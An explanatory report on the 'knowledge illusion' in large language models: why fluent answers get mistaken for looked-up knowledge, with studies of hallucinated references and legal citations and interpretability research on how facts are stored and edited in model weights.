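# The knowledge illusion in large language models: judging what stands behind a fluent answer

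## What the knowledge illusion is, and the terms needed to test it

The knowledge illusion in large language models is the mistake of taking a fluent answer as a sign that the model has the fact it states and has looked it up. A large language model is a program that produces text, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Someone who asks an assistant for a date, a title or a birthplace will usually get one in a complete, confident sentence. Sometimes the sentence reproduces a fact from the model's training, sometimes it repeats a web page the assistant just fetched, and sometimes it is a guess. Readers can seldom tell which from the wording alone.

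In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). The models answered without searching the web. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. DeepSeek gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001.

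A reader who saw only ChatGPT's reply would have had little reason to doubt it. The title sounds like a dissertation in the field, and people rarely state a title, a university and a year together unless they have checked. So the reader infers that the model has the fact and that it looked it up. In this case it did not look the fact up. It also lacked the fact, at least in the sense that matters to the reader, because it gave the wrong title, although one wrong reply cannot show that the right title is nowhere in the model.

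Newer models make fewer such errors but still make some. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2025 GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each expanded the abbreviation PGGB in a different wrong way. (One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.) Precise detail makes an invention harder to catch. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes how Claude summarized the paper as proving that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative and did not concern memory. Illingworth noticed the error only from having written the paper, and remarks that such a figure "makes a sentence feel checked".

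Fluency here means that a text is grammatical, well organised, easy to read and assured in tone. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. The hallucination is in the text, whereas the knowledge illusion is in the reader, and either can occur without the other. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A blind guess at a day and month is right about once in 365 tries. A reader who believed a lucky guess would be right about the birthday but wrong to think the model knew it. A reader who disbelieved all three wrong dates would have met three hallucinations without suffering the illusion.

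The phrase "knowledge illusion" comes from psychology. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale described the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which most people feel that they understand how something works until someone asks them for a step-by-step account. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Waytz, 2017) gives the example of a refrigerator. Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach brought the idea to a wide readership in their 2017 book *The Knowledge Illusion*. The illusion in this report is about a language model's knowledge rather than one's own. The kind of knowledge also differs, because Rozenblit and Keil found their effect in explanations of how things work and little or none of it in plain facts, which are what a reader asks an assistant for. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) later summarized the finding as most people overestimating their own understanding. That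 summary therefore does not carry over to language models without separate evidence.

Two similar terms are easy to confuse with the knowledge illusion. *The LLM Fallacy* (Kim, Yu and Yi, 2026) describes users who take work they did with a model's help as proof of their own competence, which is closer to Rozenblit and Keil's subject. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* offers the term "epistemia" for cases where an observer can no longer tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge and mistakes plausible wording for truth. Epistemia is close to the knowledge illusion but doesn't include the belief that someone or something looked the answer up.

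### How a language model produces an answer

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. The model has a fixed list of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token on the list: how likely that token is to come next. The surrounding software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

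p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token, and the bar means "given". The random draw is one reason the same question can produce three different birthdays.

The model computes the probabilities in a long calculation with its weights, also called parameters. A large model has billions of these numbers, which start out random and get useful values through pretraining. The training program takes a passage from a huge collection of text and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the passage continues with "Prague" and the model gave "Prague" a probability of 0.09, the penalty is 2.4; at 0.6, it would be 0.5. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats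 this over trillions of tokens.

That penalty measures only how well the model predicts its training text, not whether the text is true. Some things in text are far easier to predict than others. Every page of English repeats the same patterns of spelling and grammar, while a particular person's birthplace may appear on only one page in the whole collection. This is why, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, large pretrained models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open and yet get specific facts wrong. They become fluent early in training and on almost every subject, but their factual accuracy is uneven. In people, fluency and knowledge tend to go together, because someone who can talk easily about a dissertation has usually read it or at least heard of it. A reader who expects the same of a language model will go wrong most often on obscure subjects, where the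 model writes just as well but its facts are less reliable.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text. Given the line "Where was she born?", it may well continue with another quiz question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers train the same weights further on example conversations, and then on judgements, by people or by other models, of which replies are better. The model also learns at this stage when to produce an abstention, a reply stating that it does not know. Post-training greatly changes the tone and patterns of the replies, but the model still generates them one token at a time, from probabilities.

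Many assistants can also use retrieval, which means they run a search and place the text they find in the model's input before it answers. A closed-book answer comes from the model's weights alone, with no search or supplied document.

### A database and a model on the same question

Suppose somebody asks where Doran Velisk was born. Doran Velisk does not exist.

Suppose a database has a table of people with a column for birthplace, as does the knowledge base behind *KARLA* (2026), a paper on connecting language models to such records. A search for the name Velisk finds no row and returns "no record". Such gaps are common even for famous people. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gathered facts on 1,640 prominent people from Wikidata, a free public database, and obtained a birth date for 1,639 but a birthplace, precise to the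 city, for only 1,264. When a database has no birthplace for someone, the person asking can see that it is missing, though a database can also hold a wrong one.

A pretrained model receives the words "Doran Velisk was born in" and returns a probability for every token on its list. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "19" (the start of a year) | 0.24 |
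| "the" | 0.13 |
| "Prague" | 0.09 |
| "Brno" | 0.05 |
| "London" | 0.04 |
| all other tokens together | 0.45 |

The name looks vaguely Czech, so the model gives Czech cities extra probability. The probabilities must add up to one whoever the sentence is about, so there is always a next word. For "Albert Einstein was born in", the same calculation might put 0.8 on "Ulm". A program with access to the probabilities could tell these very different results apart, but the reader sees only the chosen word, and "Prague" looks as certain as "Ulm".

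After post-training, an assistant can decline to answer, but declining is also a string of tokens, and it is only one of the replies the model might produce. Suppose the reply to the question about Velisk begins with "I" (as in "I have no information about") with probability 0.3, and with "Doran" (as in "Doran Velisk was born in") with probability 0.6. Out of ten people who ask, about three will get an honest abstention and six will get a birthplace. The model always has something to output, but it need not be something false.

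Some models abstain far more often than others. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 names of bacteria, such as *Solispira lumina*, and asked 57 models, without search, to rate how much is known about each. The prompt told the models to answer "NA" if the name was not real. They did so 66% of the time, and in 33.6% of cases they rated the knowledge about a species that does not exist. GPT-5 was right on 97.5% of the names, and the small model Llama 3.2 3B on 8%. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the average is a poor guide to how the best current ones perform. However, the prompt explicitly allowed the models to abstain, which everyday questions seldom do.

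In their later article, Kalai and colleagues note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of publication titles would be, even one built from the network's own training data. They suggest this may be one reason models invent references to books and articles, although real references tend to appear in many places and should be easy to learn.

### Three claims that need different evidence

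Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that models have no explicit fact store, that models do not know facts, and that users overestimate what models know. The first is about how models work, the second is about what they can do, and the third is about what users believe.

Models have no explicit fact store in the sense of the Velisk example. They have no row for Velisk or Einstein, and no step that checks whether a row exists. Answers alone cannot show whether the weights hold facts in some less explicit form, because the same procedure produces both right and wrong answers. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model, change parts of the calculation and see which factual answers change.

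The absence of a table of facts inside a model doesn't show that it knows no facts. People know capitals, though nobody has found a table of capitals in a human brain. Whether models know facts depends largely on what "know" means. Scientific American argues that a human engages with the world, while a model engages with a distribution of words. If knowledge requires contact with the world, no test score could establish it. A more modest standard is more useful for deciding whether to rely on an answer. A fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context that resembles its training text, and the model recalls the fact when it produces it from the weights. By that standard, models do know some facts. Kalai and colleagues observe that models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong. Ellinger and Groh start from the premise that models encode a great deal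 of factual knowledge and still guess at days and cities they cannot support.

Testing for knowledge in this sense requires many closed-book questions, in several wordings, with abstentions counted separately from right answers. Counting errors alone can mislead. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a biography of the author, a researcher of modest fame, and marked every false statement. Thirteen models made none, while Grok 4 made at least nine, including invented awards. One further model answered only that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this reply as correct but counts it as a different kind of failure because it contained no biography.

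Whether users credit models with too much knowledge is independent of the other two claims. If a model gets 90 answers in 100 right and its readers expect 99, they overrate it even though it knows a lot. There would be no illusion if a model knew nothing and its readers believed none of its answers. A test therefore has to compare human confidence, the probability a reader gives that an answer is right, with the accuracy of the same answers.

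Much of the writing on the knowledge illusion does not test it. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) argues that users treat fluent answers as true when they are probabilistic guesses. It supports this with one well-known conversation, in which a Google engineer became convinced that a chatbot was a person. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone make hallucinations persuasive, but calls this speculative until somebody tests it. Mark Steyvers and colleagues did run a test with readers. According to El Ganadi's *The Illusion of Knowledge*, they found that users overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and that longer explanations raised users' confidence even when they added no accuracy.

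## Checking whether an answer was looked up

Before judging how much a model knows, a reader can do the simpler task of checking whether the assistant fetched any text before it answered. If it fetched a page, the reader can open that page and compare it with the answer. Otherwise, the answer and any references in it came from the model's weights alone.

### What changes when an assistant searches

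In a closed-book answer, the model's input consists only of the question, the earlier conversation and the developer's standing instructions. Retrieval adds several steps. The model first generates a search query, which is itself a string of tokens, in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software sends the query to a search engine and gets back a list of results, often with only a short extract from each page. It may fetch some of the pages in full and pick out the passages that best match the question. It then places the passages in the model's input, and the model writes its answer. The calculation is the same as before, with more text after the bar:

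p(next token | question, retrieved passages, answer so far)

A retrieved passage can greatly change which tokens the model is likely to generate. If the passage gives a paper's year as 2018, "2018" becomes a far more likely next token. But the model still generates the year, and a basic system doesn't check the finished sentence against the passage. The answer can therefore mix what the passage contains with what the model's weights make likely, in a smooth paragraph that doesn't show the reader which is which.

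In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model's input conflicts with its prior knowledge. They chose four business processes, such as a sales order, which normally runs from a customer's inquiry to a confirmation. They made two abnormal versions of each, one with the steps reversed and one with the step names shuffled at random. They then gave ten models an abnormal version, as either a prose description or a log of events, and asked them to produce a formal diagram of it. If the diagram resembled the normal process more than the one in the input, the researchers counted it as a clear case of prior knowledge overriding the evidence.

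Ten models each attempted two abnormal versions of each of four processes, once from prose and once from logs, for a total of 80 attempts from each source. They reverted to the normal process in 27 of the attempts from prose and 20 of those from logs. When the researchers added an instruction to disregard background knowledge and rely on the input, the numbers fell to 13 and 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average similarity on the normal descriptions, 0.80 out of 1, but scored only 0.33 on the reversed ones and 0.11 on the shuffled ones.

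A person who read that a sale begins with the confirmation might also suspect a mistake and correct it, and the experiment did not test people for comparison. This is a weaker defence of the models in the attempts where the instruction ruled out corrections. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the task is specialised, so the rates do not apply to web search. The risk probably does apply there, and it is greatest when a page contains something unusual, which is often why somebody wanted to look it up.

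### Did a search run?

Claude's summary of Illingworth's paper is a convenient case for trying out the checks. Illingworth and Kirsten Jack published the paper in 2018. It concerns poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester that supports people with mental health needs and one in Bristol that works with refugees and people seeking asylum. The participants wrote poems about environmental change, and the researchers analysed the poems to learn what the writers knew and thought about it. In its summary, written in April 2026, Claude invented the 27% finding and misdated the paper to 2019.

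Most assistants show when they search, typically with a status line while they work and a list of links afterwards. Illingworth does not mention a search or say whether Claude had the text of the paper in its input. If Claude neither searched nor had the paper, every detail in its summary, right or wrong, came from its weights. If it had the paper, the 27% would depart from the source, as in the errors that Kourani and colleagues deliberately provoked.

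A link in the answer does not prove that the assistant visited the page, because a model can generate a web address like any other text. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found signs of invented links even in models with search switched on. They collected the links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answer to research queries, and tried to open each one. When a link failed, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, which would show that the page had once existed. For four OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any of the dead links. This suggests that the models made up those addresses instead of taking them from search results, though each model had only about 20 to 35 dead links and the researchers could not inspect the systems.

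People can also be wrong about whether they have looked something up. In 2026 a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case to the High Court. In a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian said it understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

A search shows only that the software fetched something. It may have fetched the wrong page, or the answer may not match the page.

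### Does the source exist?

When a model works without search, many of the references it gives can't be found. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it in full. They ran the models without web search in April and July 2026, and looked up every title in four bibliographic indexes. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that was in none of the indexes.

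The small Ministral 3B invented a paper in 98.4% of its responses, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 10.2%. But Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time, and when it did give one, it invented the paper 21.3% of the time. For the five models released in 2026, the share of inventions was 35.3%.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The prompt asked for a complete reference, and in 50 of the 69 passages the removed reference was a published fabrication, so the models had no real reference to recover. The overall figure matches the 55% that Walters and Wilder found for GPT-3.5 in 2023 (GPT-4 had 18%), as *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts, but this doesn't mean that models have failed to improve. Walters and Wilder asked for short literature reviews, in which a model can choose papers that its training text mentions often. Supplying one particular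 missing reference is harder.

References to real papers were often wrong in their details. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. In the wrong author lists, the first author was typically correct and the co-authors were invented. One model gave the exact title of a study on the heart and fat tissue but the database number of a paper on orthodontics. A reader who clicks through has to check that the page shows the cited paper.

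Search reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, between 5.4% and 18.5% of links did not open, depending on the system, and between 3.0% and 13.3% had probably never existed, though some of these may have been real because the archive used to check them is incomplete. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rates in its "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. It gave 113 links per query on average. OpenAI's equivalent gave 41, and only 3.5% of them had probably never existed.

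Software can do this check well. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing its own links, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The much smaller GPT-5 nano called the same tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

Many invented references get past authors and editors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

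Illingworth's paper exists, so it would have passed this check. Someone who looked it up might have noticed the wrong year, but could not have told from the title or journal that there was a problem with the 27% figure.

### Does the source support the answer?

To check whether an answer was looked up, the reader has to open the source and look for the claim. Illingworth does this for every number and every statement worth repeating, and estimates that checking a figure takes about two minutes. The figure 27% does not appear in the paper.

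In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) based a large test on the same comparison. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each answer, another language model read the conversation and asked a follow-up question, until there were three answers. Every question came with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

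For the three subjects other than programming, an automated judge picked out claims and looked up the source each one cited, reading the full text where necessary, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. For example, one claim said that SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists but does not support the claim, because SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. In programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions and graded each answer as a whole.

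The results for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways, in per cent, were:

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

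Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut that of GPT-5.2 Thinking by less than a third. But with search, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on legal cases, as did Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. Specialised legal research tools with retrieval also hallucinated, at rates of 17% to 33%, in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

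On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted missing sources and unsupported content separately. With search, only 6.4% of the claims by GPT-5.2 Thinking cited a source that failed the existence check, but 51.6% had content that the source did not support. A reader who checked only that each paper existed would have caught 6.4 of the 52.6 hallucinated claims per 100 claims. One reason for the unsupported content is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. They could cite such a paper from its search result but had to fill in the rest of its content.

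Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer also reappeared in later answers in the same conversation, because the model's input includes everything it has already written. A follow-up question is therefore a poor way to check an assistant's first reply.

These percentages are not error rates for everyday questions, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult subjects and counted a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source didn't support it. By comparison, GPT-5 with reasoning and search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. But the gap between how often citations are real and how often they support the claim is too wide for the judge's mistakes to explain. The models all date from 2025,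 and stronger ones have come out since.

Illingworth has seen the same shift in everyday use. Invented references have more or less stopped, and the usual fault now is that the assistant cites a real source but claims more than it supports, for instance by reporting a correlation as a cause. Illingworth suggests asking the assistant to quote the exact sentence behind each claim, which tells the reader where to look. But the assistant generates the quotation too, so the reader still has to check that it appears in the source.

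A careful reading can also confirm a wrong claim if the page is wrong or out of date. For example, Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a real case may support the argument but no longer be good law because a later court overturned it. Checking for this requires a citator, a service that tracks what later courts have done with each decision.

### Fabricated citations in court

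Courts provide the best public record of what happens when people skip these checks, because a lawyer's opponent has good reason to look up the citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers filed a brief, researched with ChatGPT, that cited at least six non-existent decisions. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly for standing by the cases after they were questioned.

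Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, has tracked such decisions since April 2025. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations but sometimes false quotations or misstated cases. It generally leaves out mere allegations. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

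New cases seem to be arriving more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of these figures may rise as older cases are found. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the slowdown, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

The count can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. It also includes only errors that a judge noticed and wrote about, and a nonexistent case is much easier to notice than a real one that the brief misreads. A brief can contain errors even if every case it cites is real. Hicks describes recent tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points that their client had no need to give up.

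## Finding where facts are held in the weights

A closed-book answer has no source to open, so a reader who wants to know what stands behind it has to ask what the weights contain. One common argument is that they contain nothing that counts as knowledge:

1. The weights of a language model hold no separate records of facts.
2. So the model fetches nothing when it answers a closed-book question.
3. So a right answer is only a likely continuation of the text.

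If the argument is correct, every closed-book answer that looks like knowledge is an illusion, including reliable answers about Einstein's birthday and the capitals of countries. Answers alone can't settle whether it is correct, so researchers have taken models with public weights, changed parts of the calculation as it ran, and recorded which answers changed.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

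Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it copies from the token's row in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 of them. Each layer adds two further vectors to the one it receives:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

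Attention combines a token's vector with those of the tokens before it, and is the only way information moves from one token to another. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Feed-forward layers make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, which makes them an obvious place to look for facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that one can read such a layer as a collection of memories, each with a key and a value:

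FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the token's vector, and every key k and value v is a vector of weights with the same length. The product x · k multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, so it is large when x points the same way as the key. The function f turns negative results into zero. The number of memories, n, is typically four times the length of x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

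This example uses an invented layer with three memories and an input x = (2, 1). For readability, the last three columns give the scores that each value adds to three possible next tokens, instead of the value vector.

| Memory | Key | x · k | After f | "German" | "French" | "chancellor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
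| Sum of 1 and 2 | | | | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Memory 3 does not match the input and contributes nothing. Memory 1 favours "French" and memory 2 favours "chancellor", but their sum favours "German". If these were the only three tokens, "German" would have a probability of 0.58 and the other two 0.21 each. The layer therefore adds up the contents of all matching memories rather than reading out only the best match.

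Geva and colleagues found the same behaviour in a small real model, with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and collected the 25 training passages that best matched each one. Graduate students in language processing found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was usually in the wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. For values in these upper layers, the top-ranked token was the one that actually followed the key's best-matching passage up to 3.5% of the time, against 0.0004% for a random token.

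That is far above chance, but a layer's output usually combined many memories rather than coming from one. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of the examples, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single memory in it. When one memory did agree with the layer, the token was a common word like "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. The keys matched patterns of text, and the experiment did not test for facts about particular people, so a "memory" here is not necessarily an entry for Merkel or for the German language.

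### From "Angela Merkel" to "German"

Later work followed individual facts through the layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) describes the usual three-stage account of how a model gets from the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" to "German".

The model first combines information from the tokens that make up a name. "Angela Merkel" may take up several tokens, say "Angela", "Mer" and "kel", and "kel" alone doesn't identify anyone. Attention in the early layers adds information from the other two tokens to the vector at "kel". Each token's vector can only contain information from that token and the ones before it, so the whole name is first available at its last token.

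Next, the feed-forward layers add attributes of the person to that vector. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 prompts for each model that it completed correctly. They converted the vector at the last token of the name into a ranking of tokens, as the model does after its final layer. For "Iron Man", the tokens ranked highly at a late layer of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The researchers then measured what share of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 reduced it by about 88%, whereas switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

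By this point the vector at "kel" might support "chancellor", "Berlin" and "physics" as well as "German", so the model still has to pick out the attribute that completes the prompt. The vector at the last token, "is", now contains the information that the question is about a mother tongue, and attention in the upper layers uses this to extract the matching attribute from the name's vector. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the name in a band of middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

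In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector whose top-ranked token was the answer. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's own vector, so attention was selecting it and not just copying the top-ranked token. In 30.2% of these extractions, and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, the researchers also found an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) whose own weights linked the name to the answer. So even in these older models, some of the factual content was in the attention weights.

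Converting a vector into a ranking of tokens is only an approximate way to read it, particularly in the early layers. The blocking experiments do not depend on that conversion and support the same general order of events.

### Causal tracing and fact editing

The best-known attempt to locate facts inside a model is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method called causal tracing. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model normally predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". In the third, they keep the same noise but restore one internal vector to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector must carry information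 that matters for the answer.

Noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL assigned to the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 statements. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring a feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention output. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject.

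They tested this by rewriting facts. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a store that returns a value v when multiplied by a key k. The method first finds the key k\* that the layer computes for the subject, averaged over several contexts. It then searches for a value v\* that would make the model give the new answer, and changes the matrix:

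W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k\*)ᵀ, so that W′ k\* = v\*

Λ is a vector proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that normally occur, and including it limits changes to other outputs.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edit made a chosen false answer more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt had a different wording. They also asked about similar subjects for which the true answer should not have changed. The model preferred that answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. For example, after an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, but continued to place the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before. (This was already slightly wrong.)

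An edit this specific is hard to explain if the weights contain nothing about Pierre Curie. But the edits did not behave like changes to a database, where changing one row changes the answer in both directions. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" did not change the reversed statement, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needed a separate edit.

A successful edit at one layer does not show that the fact was stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each of them at several layers. Earlier edits had usually targeted layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits in the usual layers worked on those facts anyway. At layer 6, the standard choice, the editing method ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible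 increase in the new answer's probability, and over 96% at every layer they tried except the last.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location would seem most useful, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The best place to edit a fact was therefore often different from where tracing located it.

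One explanation they offer is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. An edit in one layer can then override what several others have contributed. So a successful edit shows that a layer can change the answer, but not that the original fact was stored there. This weakens Meng and colleagues' account of where facts are stored, but not the evidence that a small change to the weights can change one fact and leave most related facts unchanged.

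### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers have to process the name before the model can give the right answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, a 36-layer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each model, they chose 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly with a single token.

Their method, patching, replaces an internal vector with one from another point in the calculation or from another run. They first looked for the layer where the model finishes processing the name. To do this, they copied the name's vectors from one layer into all the layers above it, so that the higher layers could add nothing to them. The earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" was taken as the end of this processing.

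They then searched for layers that the model could do without. They used a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". They fed the starting vectors for "Angela Merkel" directly into a later layer and gave the skipped layers the vectors for "Bill Gates", so those layers could not supply anything about Merkel. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. The search makes the longest jump that works, then tries the next jump from there. In their example, a jump into layer 5 is too long because the model answers "English", but a jump into layer 4 gives "German". The next jump reaches layer 8.

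The result is a minimal path: a set of layers from which the search could leave none out. A second search, which allowed the path to end anywhere in the model, looked for a backup. The averages were as follows, with the starting vector counted as one step:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Main path: layer where it ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main path: number of steps | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
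| Prompts with a different backup path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Backup path: layer where it ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Backup path: number of steps | 9.47 | 10.47 |

In most cases, several layers, though far from all of them, had to process the name in turn to supply the fact. The "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen better than Llama, because two thirds of Llama's main paths skipped no layers. Jumps in the backup paths skipped an average of 6.46 layers in Llama and 10.4 in Qwen.

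The routes were partly interchangeable. The researchers joined the beginning of a main path to the end of the backup path for the same prompt, and at least one such combination gave the right answer for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. They also tested whether the finished vector at the end of the main path was enough by passing it to all the later layers while giving the earlier layers the Gates vectors. Llama then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.05%. For those prompts, processing the rest of the sentence also relied on unfinished versions of the name from earlier layers, so even the end of the path does not hold the whole fact.

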